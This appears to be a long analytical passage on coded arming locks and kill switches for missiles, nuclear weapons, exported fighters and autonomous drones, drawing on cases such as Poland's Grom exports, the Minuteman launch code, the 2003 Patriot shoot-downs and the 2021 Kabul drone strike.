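Poland exported shoulder-fired missiles with some form of code in 2007, although Small Arms Survey believed in 2015 that no such missile yet had a secure control of this kind. The evidence appeared in a footnote to *Weapons of the War in Ukraine* (2021), Conflict Armament Research's investigation of weapons that Ukrainian forces had recovered from Russian-backed groups in the east of the country. The weapons included two launch tubes and a gripstock, the reusable trigger assembly, from the Grom, a Polish missile based on a Soviet design.

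According to The War Zone's *Poland Sold Shoulder-Fired Anti-Aircraft Missiles With Coded Locks To Prevent Unauthorized Use*, the Polish government confirmed that it had approved a shipment of Grom missiles to Georgia in 2007 and that Groms have "individual starting codes" to prevent unauthorized use. The War Zone called this the first confirmed case of such a control on a shoulder-fired missile. Georgia had never approved passing the missiles on. Russian forces most likely picked them up during the war of August 2008, when Georgian troops abandoned some of their missiles.

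One of the recovered tubes had a battery unit attached but no missile, which suggests that someone fired the missile. An unauthorized user may have got past the code, but the tube does not show who fired the missile, where they fired it, or whether they had the code. Poland has not explained how the system works. If the code unlocks a missile permanently, for instance, a Georgian soldier could have entered it in 2008 and then left the missile behind for anyone to use.

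The other tube still held its missile but had no battery unit. A Grom cannot fire without one, so this tube is not evidence that the code stopped anybody.

The Georgian army's experience may be better evidence of whether locks are practical. Polish authorities say the army fired many of its Groms in the 2008 war. If those missiles had starting codes, as Poland's statement implies, soldiers managed to use locked weapons in a short war against a much stronger enemy. No public account gives the number that failed to fire or the time it took to enter a code.

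The case also shows how little outsiders may know about locks already in service. *High-tech weapons sow fears of chip sabotage* (De Luce, 2011) reported that specialists saw no evidence of remote kill switches in non-nuclear weapons and expected few manufacturers to want them. By then, the Groms had been in Georgia for about four years, and their starting code is a lock, though not a remote switch. Matt Schroeder, a researcher at Small Arms Survey, told The War Zone of reports that Polish manufacturers had also developed a control for the Piorun, a newer missile. There is also evidence that the CIA explored a missile whose use would be limited by place and time.

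### The dispersal bargain

Many American commanders at first disliked permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons, because a lock might stop a weapon from working when they needed it. By the usual account, they came to accept the locks partly because a president could then allow more warheads near the front and at higher readiness. Without locks, a president who did not trust the arrangements at a foreign airfield could keep the warheads in a distant depot, where they would take longer to use.

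Similarly, Cordesman suggested that locks could let a government reluctant to arm rebels send missiles it would otherwise keep at home. Zittrain warned that locks might lead governments to transfer more weapons overall, and that if the locks then proved easy to defeat, the world would be worse off than before.

Suppose a government would give an ally 100 unlocked missiles and one in ten would end up in the wrong hands, all ten of them usable. If the government instead sends 1,000 because they have locks, and the same share is diverted, 100 end up in the wrong hands, so the locks reduce the danger only if more than 90 of those stay locked. Missiles of one model also share a design, so a method that defeats one lock may defeat them all.

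The bargain, in which commanders accept locks to get something they want, mostly fails for cheap drones. It worked for nuclear weapons because civilian leaders were holding back something commanders wanted. The Pentagon already intends to give every squad expendable drones without requiring locks first. An infantry commander who accepted locks would therefore take on extra work and a new way for the weapon to fail, without getting any more drones.

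Coded arming locks have a better chance with weapons that governments still hold back, such as long-range drones for export. Cost is also a weaker objection to a kill switch on a strategic drone than on a shoulder-fired missile, according to Modern Diplomacy's *The Programmable Diplomatic Kill Switch* (2017).

Governments could also encourage the use of locks by allowing drones that have them to attack autonomously. An army that requires an operator to approve every strike might waive that rule for drones whose locks let them attack only within one valley for forty minutes. Commanders would have a strong reason to want locks, since their drones could keep attacking when the enemy jammed the radio link. But the locks would also increase the number of attacks that no human approves individually. Anyone who supports locks as a restraint on autonomous weapons has to decide whether that increase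 is acceptable.

### Proposals for autonomous weapons

A few authors have designed controls for autonomy itself. In *Humanitarian Algorithms*, Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, proposed a "codified key" for autonomous weapons. The key is a record that the weapon generates from its own sensor data each time it detects a target, not a secret code that a commander issues. It contains the time, the weapon's identity and how the weapon classified the target, including whether the target is hostile and whether it is a combatant.

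The key then triggers one of fourteen rules. One permits a preprogrammed attack, another forbids the attack, and a third prompts a human operator to carry it out. Others disarm the weapon if noncombatants capture it, or stop it from attacking once a ceasefire timetable takes effect. If a key triggers two rules at once, the weapon cancels both and waits for a new key.

Musandu presents this as an improvement on the roboticist Ronald Arkin's earlier "ethical governor", which checks an attack after the weapon has selected it. In Musandu's scheme, the weapon stays off until its description of the target satisfies the rules. This could prevent some unlawful attacks, but it does not require a human command at the time of the attack. If the software mistakes a farmer for a soldier, it produces a key that fits the rule for attacking soldiers. Musandu published a protocol without computer code, so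 there is nothing to test yet.

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which Blycha and colleagues published in November 2026, is closer to an arming lock because its limits come from a named officer. As described earlier, it registers each AI system under a responsible person. A planner writes a mission plan in the usual military format and pairs its paragraphs with rules a computer can check. An officer approves the plan with a cryptographic signature. A dedicated chip in the vehicle then receives the rules and blocks any action outside them, even when the radio link is down.

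The plan sets limits on area, time and type of target. If the vehicle loses contact, its authority ends when it reaches those limits. If a cancellation gets through, the chip stops the vehicle. For the most serious attacks, the plan can require separate approval from a commander and a legal officer. A machine that directs a swarm can pass on only part of its own authority, so no drone in the swarm can have wider permission than the machine directing it.

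Blycha and colleagues defend this as human control exercised in advance. An investor who sets the prices at which a computer may buy and sell shares is responsible for the trades it makes within those limits, even though they happen too fast for anyone to approve. In the same way, an officer could control many fast machines by deciding beforehand what they may do. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the rules cannot prevent anything their drafter failed to mention. That weakness matters more in war than in share trading, because the enemy is trying to create situations the drafter did not foresee.

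The worked example for the architecture is a fictional search-and-rescue drone that loses its radio link in the mountains. Simulations to measure how much harm the architecture would prevent are still only planned, and its detailed application to autonomous weapons is left for a later paper. The company LexChip has filed a provisional patent application for enforcement on the device itself, but such an application does not require a working chip.

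## The case that locks would cost armies more than they save

The military objection to arming locks is that a weapon that fails to fire when needed also gets people killed. Suppose an army fires 1,000 locked missiles at aircraft attacking its troops, and the lock wrongly stays shut one percent of the time, so ten shots fail. If each failure leads to two deaths on average, the lock causes twenty deaths, and it has to prevent more than twenty elsewhere to be worth having.

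A stolen missile that brought down an airliner could kill ten times as many, so locks might still save lives overall. But the twenty dead would be the army's own soldiers, while the passengers would probably be strangers in another country. An army deciding whether to buy locks would bear nearly all the losses and get only part of the benefit.

Whether locks would do an army more harm than good depends heavily on how often they fail. No public account gives a failure rate, even for Georgia's coded Grom missiles. Nuclear locks have been in service for about sixty years, but nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the locks have never had to open for a real attack. Their history is better evidence of how officers behave when they think a lock may get in their way.

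### Slow acceptance of the nuclear locks

American commanders resisted PALs because they feared that the locks would reduce their independence and might malfunction in a crisis. In 1974, twelve years after Kennedy's order, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger learned that many tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range battlefield weapons, still had none. Fitting the rest took about two more years, and in 1981 about half of the weapons in Europe still had only mechanical locks. Missile submarines had no comparable coded control until the 1990s, partly because radio contact with a submerged boat is difficult and a crew that could not receive a code could not have fired.

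Concerns about reliability explain only part of the delay. In *When your security is too secure*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Bellovin (2025) attributes much of the resistance to politics. Kennedy's order arose from worries about weapons based abroad, but senior generals, who thought him too young, inexperienced and liberal, took it as a sign that he distrusted them.

The generals' resistance is therefore weak evidence that the locks were unreliable, and better evidence that a military can delay locks it dislikes for more than a decade, even when the president has ordered them.

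### Eight zeros

The best-known story about nuclear locks concerns the Minuteman, a long-range U.S. missile kept in underground silos. Before a Minuteman would respond to a launch command, its crew had to "enable" it with a code. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Bruce Blair (2004) wrote that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had quietly set this code to eight zeros. Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, recalled a checklist that required crews to make sure nobody had dialed in any digit but zero. In Blair's view, the command worried much less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock that might delay a real order. Robert McNamara, the former defense secretary who had insisted on the locks, was "absolutely shocked and outraged" when Blair told him.

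The Air Force denied the story, telling the House Armed Services Committee that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). The wording is ambiguous, because the United States has never fired a Minuteman in war, so in one sense its crews have never used any code to enable one for an attack.

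Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's own documents. In the 1973 technical manual, the code switches are set to 00000000 "under normal conditions". That proves little by itself, because any combination lock shows some number when nobody is using it. Blair's better evidence is that the launch checklist had no step for entering a different code, and the crew only turned a switch.

The most informative document is the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which describes a plan to remove the enable code from the launch control centers and send it to crews with the launch order. Until then, crews had the code in the control center, whatever its digits were.

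According to Bellovin, the code was meant to restrain the launch crews, since senior officers had access to it anyway. An older safeguard required two people to turn two keys, several meters apart, within a few seconds of each other. From what Bellovin has read, launch officers had worked out how one person could turn both alone. If the crews also had the code, there was little technical protection against them.

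Accounts differ on why the Air Force finally changed the system. Bellovin credits Blair, who took the matter to Congress. According to the official history, as Blair quotes it, the command wanted fewer crews, which meant letting one of the two officers on duty sleep, and it needed a real code to make up for having only one officer awake. Both accounts may be true.

A drone unit could make its locks useless in the same way. An officer who can set an authorization token to expire after forty minutes may also be able to set it to last a year and cover the whole country. The army would then pay for the locks and suffer their failures while gaining almost no control.

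The 1977 change suggests solving this by taking the choice away from the unit. A lock could, for example, reject any token that lasts longer than six hours, with no setting that a local officer could change. But a limit that often stopped legitimate attacks would create strong pressure to remove it. The Strategic Air Command accepted a working lock when doing so made possible a saving it wanted.

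### Ten seconds to fire

A Stinger crew has almost no time to enter a code. Crews train to fire within ten seconds, a tighter limit than the battery's 45 seconds. Small Arms Survey notes that the operator has to hold the trigger and track the aircraft for three to five of those ten seconds before the missile launches, which leaves perhaps six seconds for everything else. A jet flying at 250 meters per second covers 2.5 kilometers in ten seconds, so if a crew spent another ten seconds typing a code, the jet might drop its bombs before they could fire.

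A lock that checks its location could be even slower. A satellite-navigation receiver in daily use takes about thirty seconds to find its position, and one that has just come out of storage takes far longer. Keeping the receiver ready would require an extra battery, which someone would have to inspect and charge. The missile was designed to sit in storage for years with little or no maintenance, and any modification could make it less reliable.

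Soldiers under attack also make mistakes. A frightened soldier who keeps misreading a digit may lose the only weapon within reach if the missile destroys itself after several wrong codes. Removing that feature would give a thief more chances to defeat the lock.

The belt-worn box that identifies friendly aircraft sounds a tone when an aircraft sends the right reply, but the soldier can ignore the tone and fire. An arming lock would remove that discretion, even when the soldier correctly judges that the equipment is wrong.

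Crews can avoid most of the delay by unlocking their missiles before the battle. The American B-1 bomber worked this way when it carried nuclear weapons on alert. The Air Force unlocked the weapons' permissive action links (PALs) before takeoff, and a separate coded switch kept the crew from using the weapons until an authorization arrived. If a Stinger crew had renewed its permission beforehand, the missile would need to check only the date when fired, and a satellite time signal can supply the date in less than a millisecond.

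However, unlocking weapons early gives up some of the protection. A missile unlocked at dawn for 24 hours will work for anyone who captures it at noon. Nuclear weapons have a similar weakness. According to an article in War on the Rocks, American controls focus on preventing use before the president authorizes it, and the danger of an unauthorized launch grows after a first limited strike.

For shoulder-fired missiles, this may be a reasonable trade-off. If an army has 1,000 missiles and only 50 are with crews at the front, the other 950 can stay locked. Stored missiles are a large part of the theft problem. In 2011 anti-government forces in Libya looted one of the world's largest stocks.

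The tradeoff is worse for a drone that chooses its own targets, because the lock is supposed to prevent long authorizations. Its crew could load a short-lived token just before launch, which would take no time during the attack. But an enemy could then block its renewal by jamming the radio, and the drone would become harmless when the token expired.

### Switches in a supplier's hands

Governments that import weapons also worry that someone abroad may control the lock. Small Arms Survey asks whether a supplier would hand over the equipment for renewing codes along with the missiles. It suggests that deciding who authorizes use might be harder than the engineering.

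After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials debated whether to give Pakistan PAL technology for its nuclear weapons. They decided that the law did not allow it, and some feared that sharing the design would teach Pakistan too much about American warheads. *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007) quotes a New York Times report that the Pakistanis suspected American technology might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States turn off their weapons. Pakistan's Foreign Office called the report distorted, according to Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007). No public evidence shows that the United States planned such a switch.

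According to Feroz Hassan Khan's *Nuclear Security in Pakistan*, Pakistan accepted American training in nuclear security but declined technology it considered intrusive. To install an American PAL, it would have had to share details of its warhead design. It relied instead on its own arrangements, including rules that require two or sometimes three people to act together, and technical barriers built into the weapons. American officials believed that Pakistan had also developed its own version of a PAL, so it seems to have objected to foreign locks rather than to locks in general.

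Similar fears spread through Europe in March 2025, after President Trump paused military aid to Ukraine. Newspapers asked whether the United States could remotely disable the F-35, an American fighter that many allies fly. Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'* (2025) reported that the Pentagon office running the program flatly denied the jet had a kill switch. The defense analyst Stacie Pettyjohn agreed but said the jets would "quickly be hobbled" without American maintenance, spare parts and computer networks.

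Foreign F-35 operators depend on outside support for both mission data and repairs. Before a mission, crews load files describing enemy air defenses, and these files rely on work at American facilities (Trevithick and Rogoway, 2025, *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*). Many electronic components are in sealed boxes that the owner has to send away for repair. In 2019, after Turkey bought a Russian air defense system, the United States expelled it from the F-35 program and blocked delivery of jets Turkey had already paid for. Israel is the one buyer with an agreement to operate outside the American network, install its own software and do its own major maintenance.

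Portugal's defense minister, Nuno Melo, warned that "this ally of ours" could limit the use of the F-35 (Fortune, 2025). Canada also began to reconsider most of its planned purchase of nearly ninety of the jets. A year later, Schneier on Security's *Jailbreaking the F-35 Fighter Jet* (2026) reported that the Dutch defense secretary said he could "jailbreak" the planes to accept other companies' software.

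A supplier that held the codes could stop every weapon at the next renewal, possibly in the middle of a battle. Withholding spare parts takes time to ground a fleet, and the buyer can see it happening. Some conclude that a lock would add little to a buyer's existing dependence on the supplier, which is therefore only partly right for an F-35. Zittrain's warning that supplier-held switches would drive buyers away also applies more strongly to cheap drones than to a stealth fighter, because drones are much easier to replace.

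The United States reportedly modified the HIMARS rocket launchers it sent to Ukraine during the war with Russia so that they could not fire ATACMS missiles, some of which can reach 300 kilometers (Trevithick 2022, *Ukrainian HIMARS Can't Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles*, citing the Wall Street Journal). The launchers could still fire rockets with a range of about 70 kilometers. American officials wanted to reduce the risk of a wider war, and some feared that Ukraine might break its promise not to strike Russian territory with American weapons. The change would also have stopped Ukraine from firing ATACMS obtained from another country.

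The Pentagon declined to comment on the configuration of the launchers, and it is unclear whether the change was in the software or the hardware. Either way, it blocked a type of missile and did not require a code, so it was not an arming lock. Opponents of locks see a supplier restricting an army that is fighting for its country's survival, while advocates see a government sending valuable weapons that it might otherwise have kept at home.

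In October 2026 Ukrainian forces ran into another external limit when their Starshield terminals, which connect to a SpaceX military satellite service, lost their connection above about 160 kilometers per hour. Kauffmann (2026), in *Ukraine Just Exposed the Weakness in Canada's F-35 Gamble*, a newsletter article drawing on Associated Press reporting, describes the effect on drones chasing much faster Russian attack aircraft. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that any such limits were up to the American military and ultimately the president, according to Marinero (2026), in *The F-35's Software Dependencies*. Trump denied ordering them. The drones had not changed, but they could no longer do their job, and their users did not know whom to hold responsible. The dispute also led the software company Palantir to promise that its system for NATO had no kill switch, according to Euronews' *Palantir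 vows NATO AI system has no ‘kill switch’ after Starlink row* (2026).

The American government has the same fear about its own suppliers. In June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers military and intelligence uses of AI and orders a revision of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. It requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which American forces depend. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell's analysis, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), interprets this as covering AI companies that want to limit how the government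 uses their products.

The clause would let an army lock its own drones if it held the keys, and the memorandum even requires military AI to be "controllable". A lock that needed renewal codes from the manufacturer might not be allowed, because the manufacturer could disable the drones by withholding the codes. The clause also mentions the government's "knowledge and approval", but it is unclear whether this phrase applies only to modifying a system or also to disabling one. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) adopts the broader reading, under which a company could disable a system with federal approval. The narrower reading would bar a company from having the power to disable a system at all, which might exclude even a contractor that loaded keys for the army.

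A buyer that fears its supplier could control the keys itself. The manufacturer would deliver each weapon without keys, and the buyer would create and install its own. This works technically, but the buyer would still need some assurance that the chip contained no second, hidden key. The supplier would also lose its veto over how the weapons were used. If Iraq had held all the keys to its American tanks, for example, the United States could not have used the locks to stop it from misusing them. Rebels who held all the keys to their missiles could pass on working missiles to anyone.

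### Which weapons to lock

Armies could avoid much of the cost by locking only weapons that choose their own targets. A soldier with a Stinger decides whether to fire at a particular aircraft when it is in front of him, so a lock would mainly protect against theft. A loitering munition that selects its own target may attack half an hour after anyone last considered whether it should, and a lock could stop it from attacking after its permission expires.

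A lock that wrongly stays closed may also do less harm on an autonomous weapon than on a Stinger missile. If a loitering munition sent to hunt for parked vehicles fails to arm, its unit can often send another, but a Stinger crew under attack may not get a second shot.

Some defensive weapons are an exception, because they choose targets but have only seconds to act. Warships carry automatic guns that can detect an incoming missile and shoot it down faster than a sailor could approve the shot. A captain could authorize such a gun in advance for a whole passage through dangerous waters, but a lock that stayed open that long would provide little control, and if it failed to open, the ship could be sunk. It would probably be better to leave these guns unlocked and rely on the crew to switch them off.

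Even a narrow rule would be hard to apply to drones. A manufacturer has to build a separate lock circuit into the weapon, but a later software update may let the weapon choose targets. An army could buy 10,000 unlocked drones that need an operator for every strike, then install new software during a war that lets them select targets. To be ready for that change, the army would have to pay for locks on drones that did not yet need them.

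## The case that a lock leaves the choice of target unchecked

Some critics of autonomous weapons would object even to a lock that never failed and cost nothing. To them, human control means that a person looks at the vehicle the drone is about to hit and judges it a proper target. A lock can establish only that someone with authority permitted an attack within a certain area and time.

### Meaningful human control

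The critics want what is usually called "meaningful human control", although nobody has settled what the phrase requires. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023), the International Committee of the Red Cross, a humanitarian organization that promotes the laws of war, called in 2021 for people to supervise autonomous weapons effectively and be able to intervene and switch them off in time. It also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that select and attack people.

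Bode and Watts catalogued 24 types of loitering munition and concluded that as these weapons rely more on sensors to find targets, an operator's control over a specific attack may become "more nominal than meaningful". They want a person to assess each target directly, in real time.

Bode and Watts also want limits on how long such weapons operate and over what area, and they want autonomous ones kept out of populated places. A lock could enforce these limits, with a boundary that excluded towns. But they would also ban machine learning from targeting because it makes attacks harder to predict and explain, and a lock doesn't affect how the software finds its targets.

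American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and avoids the word "control". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct control, such as an operator's power to override the machine, from indirect control, which comes from designing and testing the machine so that people can trust it. The American delegation to UN talks on autonomous weapons favored indirect control, arguing that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve the weapon's suggestions exercises "little, if any, judgment".

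The delegation was defending automation, but its argument also applies to locks. An officer who signs every token out of habit, or hurries through a machine-generated list of targets, still fully meets the lock's requirements.

### Command in advance

Devitt, like Blycha and colleagues, answers the critics that a commander can make the judgment beforehand. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", in which a commander would state what an autonomous weapon may do when nobody can supervise it. It is modeled on the advance care directive, a document in which patients state what treatment they would accept if they became unable to decide.

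The commander would first work through simulated missions with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. The simulation would slow down decisions that a machine makes too fast for people to follow, and speed up missions that are too slow to hold people's attention. The commander would then sign a directive covering the situations they had studied. With time to think and experts to consult, the commander could well make a better judgment than a tired operator with ten seconds to decide.

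Devitt suggests nine kinds of content for a directive, including the weapon's capabilities, the terrain and weather it can handle, the permitted missions, the commander's attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. A lock could enforce very little of this beyond the area and the time. It could reject a token that did not cite a current directive, but the officer who signed the token might not have read the directive.

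The medical precedent is also discouraging. Devitt acknowledges much evidence that care directives often make no difference to the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and real cases rarely match the form. War is at least as unpredictable. Devitt replies that a machine can be limited to a few functions and will not change its mind about the agreement. The proposal is also modest. It would require an army that thought a weapon justified to write down why, and it does not endorse any particular weapon.

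Command in advance works best where almost nothing except targets can appear. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from an American think tank, gives the example of CAPTOR, a mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979. It was anchored in deep water, ignored surface ships, and released a torpedo when it heard a hostile submarine. There were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the mines were. The officer who activated a CAPTOR had therefore already settled nearly every question about its targets, far more than an officer who sends a drone to search a busy road has settled.

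### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot is an American air defense system. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorize each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries whose crews had authority to fire shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. The Patriot computer classified the descending plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery sent a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because its transponder had lost power. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

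The official British summary, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the crew had followed their rules for self-defense. It criticized the computer's criteria for recognizing such missiles, which covered types from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have, and training that taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. The American inquiry found no negligence and agreed that the crew had followed the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

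A token that put those rules into code would have permitted the launch. A stricter lock that required headquarters to approve each shot might have saved the Tornado by using up the minute available to fire, but it would have delayed a shot at a real missile just as much. The battery might also have lacked the codes to open such a lock. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew had not loaded one of the two sets of codes they needed to identify friendly aircraft. The British inquiry thought the poor connection to headquarters might have contributed to the missing codes.

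After this accident, commanders improvised something close to a lock by having batteries put their launchers on standby (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017). The system could still track and select targets automatically, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, thought commanders wanted a second look before each shot.

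On April 2, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor turned on its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it.

US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account of the order. Its summary stated that the command center had ordered the launch of two missiles, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). A coded lock would have opened under either account, because the officer who gave the order was authorized to give it.

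In Hawley's version, however, a lock could have changed one step. The officer gave an order that sounded like a preparation, but might have realized that the order would start an attack if the lock had required signing a token marked "attack this track". This is an argument for making the wording of an authorization match its effect, which a well-designed lock could do.

A second signature would probably not have helped. According to Central Command, two batteries and the command center all mistook the jet for a missile, and each one's report made the others more confident. Unlike the two safety features in a fuze, two officers who rely on the same kind of radar and software may easily fail together.

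The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval for each shot, even in self-defense. This restriction was as strict as any lock, and Hawley writes that it effectively took Patriot "out of the fight", because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain approval. Patriot did not fire again in that campaign, and fortunately Iraq had no more ballistic missiles for it to shoot at.

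More broadly, Hawley complains that American air defenses had operated for about twenty years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. In practice, officials treated it as met if a person was at the controls. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Requiring the crew to enter a code before each shot would not improve their training.

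### The Kabul strike of 2021

In the Patriot cases, people had a minute or less to judge a symbol on a screen. On August 29, 2021, American forces watched a car in Kabul for about eight hours before attacking it, and still misidentified it as a threat.

Three days earlier, a bombing at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians. The attackers belonged to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, and intelligence suggested that the group would use a white Toyota Corolla in its next attack. General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, described what followed in a press briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). A white Corolla stopped at a compound that analysts had linked to ISIS-K, and American forces followed it with up to six Reaper drones. They saw men load the car and took the items for explosives. That afternoon, they destroyed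 the car with a single missile while it was parked about three kilometers from the airport. The strike killed ten civilians, including seven children.

McKenzie acknowledged that the intelligence had been wrong about this car. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, led a separate inquiry. His *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) records interviews with 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that Said found no violation of law and blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication. Janes reported that Said did not question the original intelligence and thought the mistake was connecting it to that house and car.

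McKenzie said the Kabul attack "was not a rushed strike", but Said concluded that eight hours had left too little time for the careful analysis that might have caught the error, according to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*. CBS News reported that video showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed at the time.

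A lock would have opened at every step, because the commanders had authority, the car was where they thought it was, and the missile hit the vehicle they had chosen. Even a token limited to that car, that compound and the next five minutes would have been valid.

Said recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias, better information sharing during a strike, and a review of how teams check for civilians. A lock could support the first by requiring a signature from someone outside the team who was assigned to look for reasons not to attack. It could confirm that this person had signed, but not that they had looked carefully enough to see the child.

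The Kabul strike also counts against the critics, because people deliberated at length about that particular attack and got it wrong. CNAS cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which mistaken identification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties caused by American forces. People made most of those mistakes, and CNAS expects better software to reduce them.

Critics can still point to the investigation afterward, in which Said could question the people who had chosen the car and reconstruct their reasoning. If a drone had selected the same car under a token for "ISIS-K vehicles", investigators would have found a valid signature but no person who had chosen that car.

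### What a token for military vehicles permits

In the earlier example, an officer authorizes twelve loitering munitions to attack in a valley for forty minutes. The token might specify "military vehicles", and the valley might contain 5 of them and 500 civilian ones. The munitions use a classifier, a program that sorts objects into types. It recognizes 90 percent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1 percent of civilian ones as military.

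On average, the classifier will flag 4.5 of the military vehicles and 5 of the civilian ones. It classifies 99 percent of civilian vehicles correctly, but more than half of the vehicles it flags are civilian because there are a hundred times as many civilian vehicles as military ones. The lock does not distinguish between the two groups, so the token permits attacks on every flagged vehicle, and the officer has sent enough munitions to hit them all.

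Patriot faced an even more lopsided ratio in Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 flights by allied aircraft and only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. Patriot shot down two allied aircraft, which was only about one in every 20,000 flights but two of its eleven engagements, or 18 percent. The board concluded that a largely automatic system would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

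A lock can improve these odds indirectly by shrinking the area. The valley token covered a circle with a radius of 3 kilometers. If the officer knows all five military vehicles are within 1 kilometer of some point, a token limited to that circle would cover only about 56 civilian vehicles, assuming traffic is evenly spread. The classifier would then flag about 0.6 civilian vehicles instead of 5, and nearly nine in ten flagged vehicles would be military. This benefit depends on the officer knowing where the targets are.

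The calculation also assumes the error rate stays the same. Devitt gives the example of a ground robot that is 95 percent confident it has found an enemy truck. That confidence may be justified in good light on familiar ground, but the robot might be looking at cardboard wheels the enemy has set up, or fog might make every vehicle look like a truck. All twelve munitions carry the same software, so fog could mislead them all at once.

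An officer signing a token for a class of targets would need to know how often the software errs in such conditions. No army appears to have published an error rate from combat in 2025 or 2026. Reports of friendly fire have continued. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* discusses a jet that was mistakenly shot down in early 2026, without any deaths. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* covers another American fighter that its own side shot down. Such cases are weak evidence about target-recognition software, since a person may have made the mistake. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of friendly aircraft that the same defenses correctly ignored.

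*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that armies have to deal with unreliable software before they buy it, because operators can do little about it later. It proposes certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, to establish where a weapon can be trusted and when it is most likely to fail. The officer could learn from such a certificate roughly what a token for "military vehicles" permits, which the lock cannot show.

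### Tying a token to a target

Supporters of locks can reply that a token could specify a single target instead of a whole class, so that the officer's signature would record a judgment about that target. The three main ways to do this leave the weapon with very different amounts of freedom.

| Token tied to | What it excludes | What happens if the target moves | Autonomy that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
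| Coordinates | Attacks anywhere else | The weapon hits an empty spot, or whoever has arrived there | Flying to the point |
| An image or a radar or video track | Other objects, while the software follows the right one | The software may lose the target or switch to a similar one | Following a target that a person chose |
| A class within an area | Objects that the software puts in other classes | The weapon can search for it, and may find something that resembles it | Finding and choosing the target |

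Coordinates are the only one of these that a lock can check by itself. They work for bridges, bunkers and parked vehicles, but a car traveling at 40 kilometers per hour moves about 670 meters in a minute. A token for its last known position would soon be useless, or would permit an attack on someone else.

Identifying the target by a track allows for movement, but only the targeting software can follow the track, and it may pick up a different vehicle after the target drives behind a building. An image can also match too many vehicles, since a large city may contain thousands of white Corollas. A designer could give the lock a camera and its own matching program, but that would add the kind of complicated software that the lock's separate circuit was supposed to keep out.

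A track can also be false from the start, like the ballistic missile track that led Patriot to fire on April 2. A token tied to that track would have been valid, and the interceptor would still have hit the F/A-18.

Weapons are usually made autonomous so that they can find their own targets, and only a token that authorizes a class of targets lets them do so. The Pentagon makes the same distinction, calling a weapon semi-autonomous if a person selects the target or a specific group of targets, even if the weapon completes the attack alone. A token that records a person's choice of target more closely therefore leaves less autonomy for the lock to control.

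The Pentagon has rejected one weapon that would have needed a class token. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, developed after the 1991 Gulf War, could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for mobile missile launchers. With the traffic and classifier from the valley example, a search of that size would falsely flag about 28 civilian vehicles. The real weapon passed its tests, but CNAS reports that defense leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially over larger areas or longer missions.

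An officer could combine the methods by authorizing an attack on any military vehicle within 200 meters of a point where someone has just seen one. In the valley, a circle of that size would contain about two civilian vehicles on average, and the classifier would mistake one of them for a military vehicle in only about one attack in 45. The combination might work well against a parked radar or a gun in a firing position, but a tank moving at 30 kilometers per hour from the center could leave the circle in 24 seconds.

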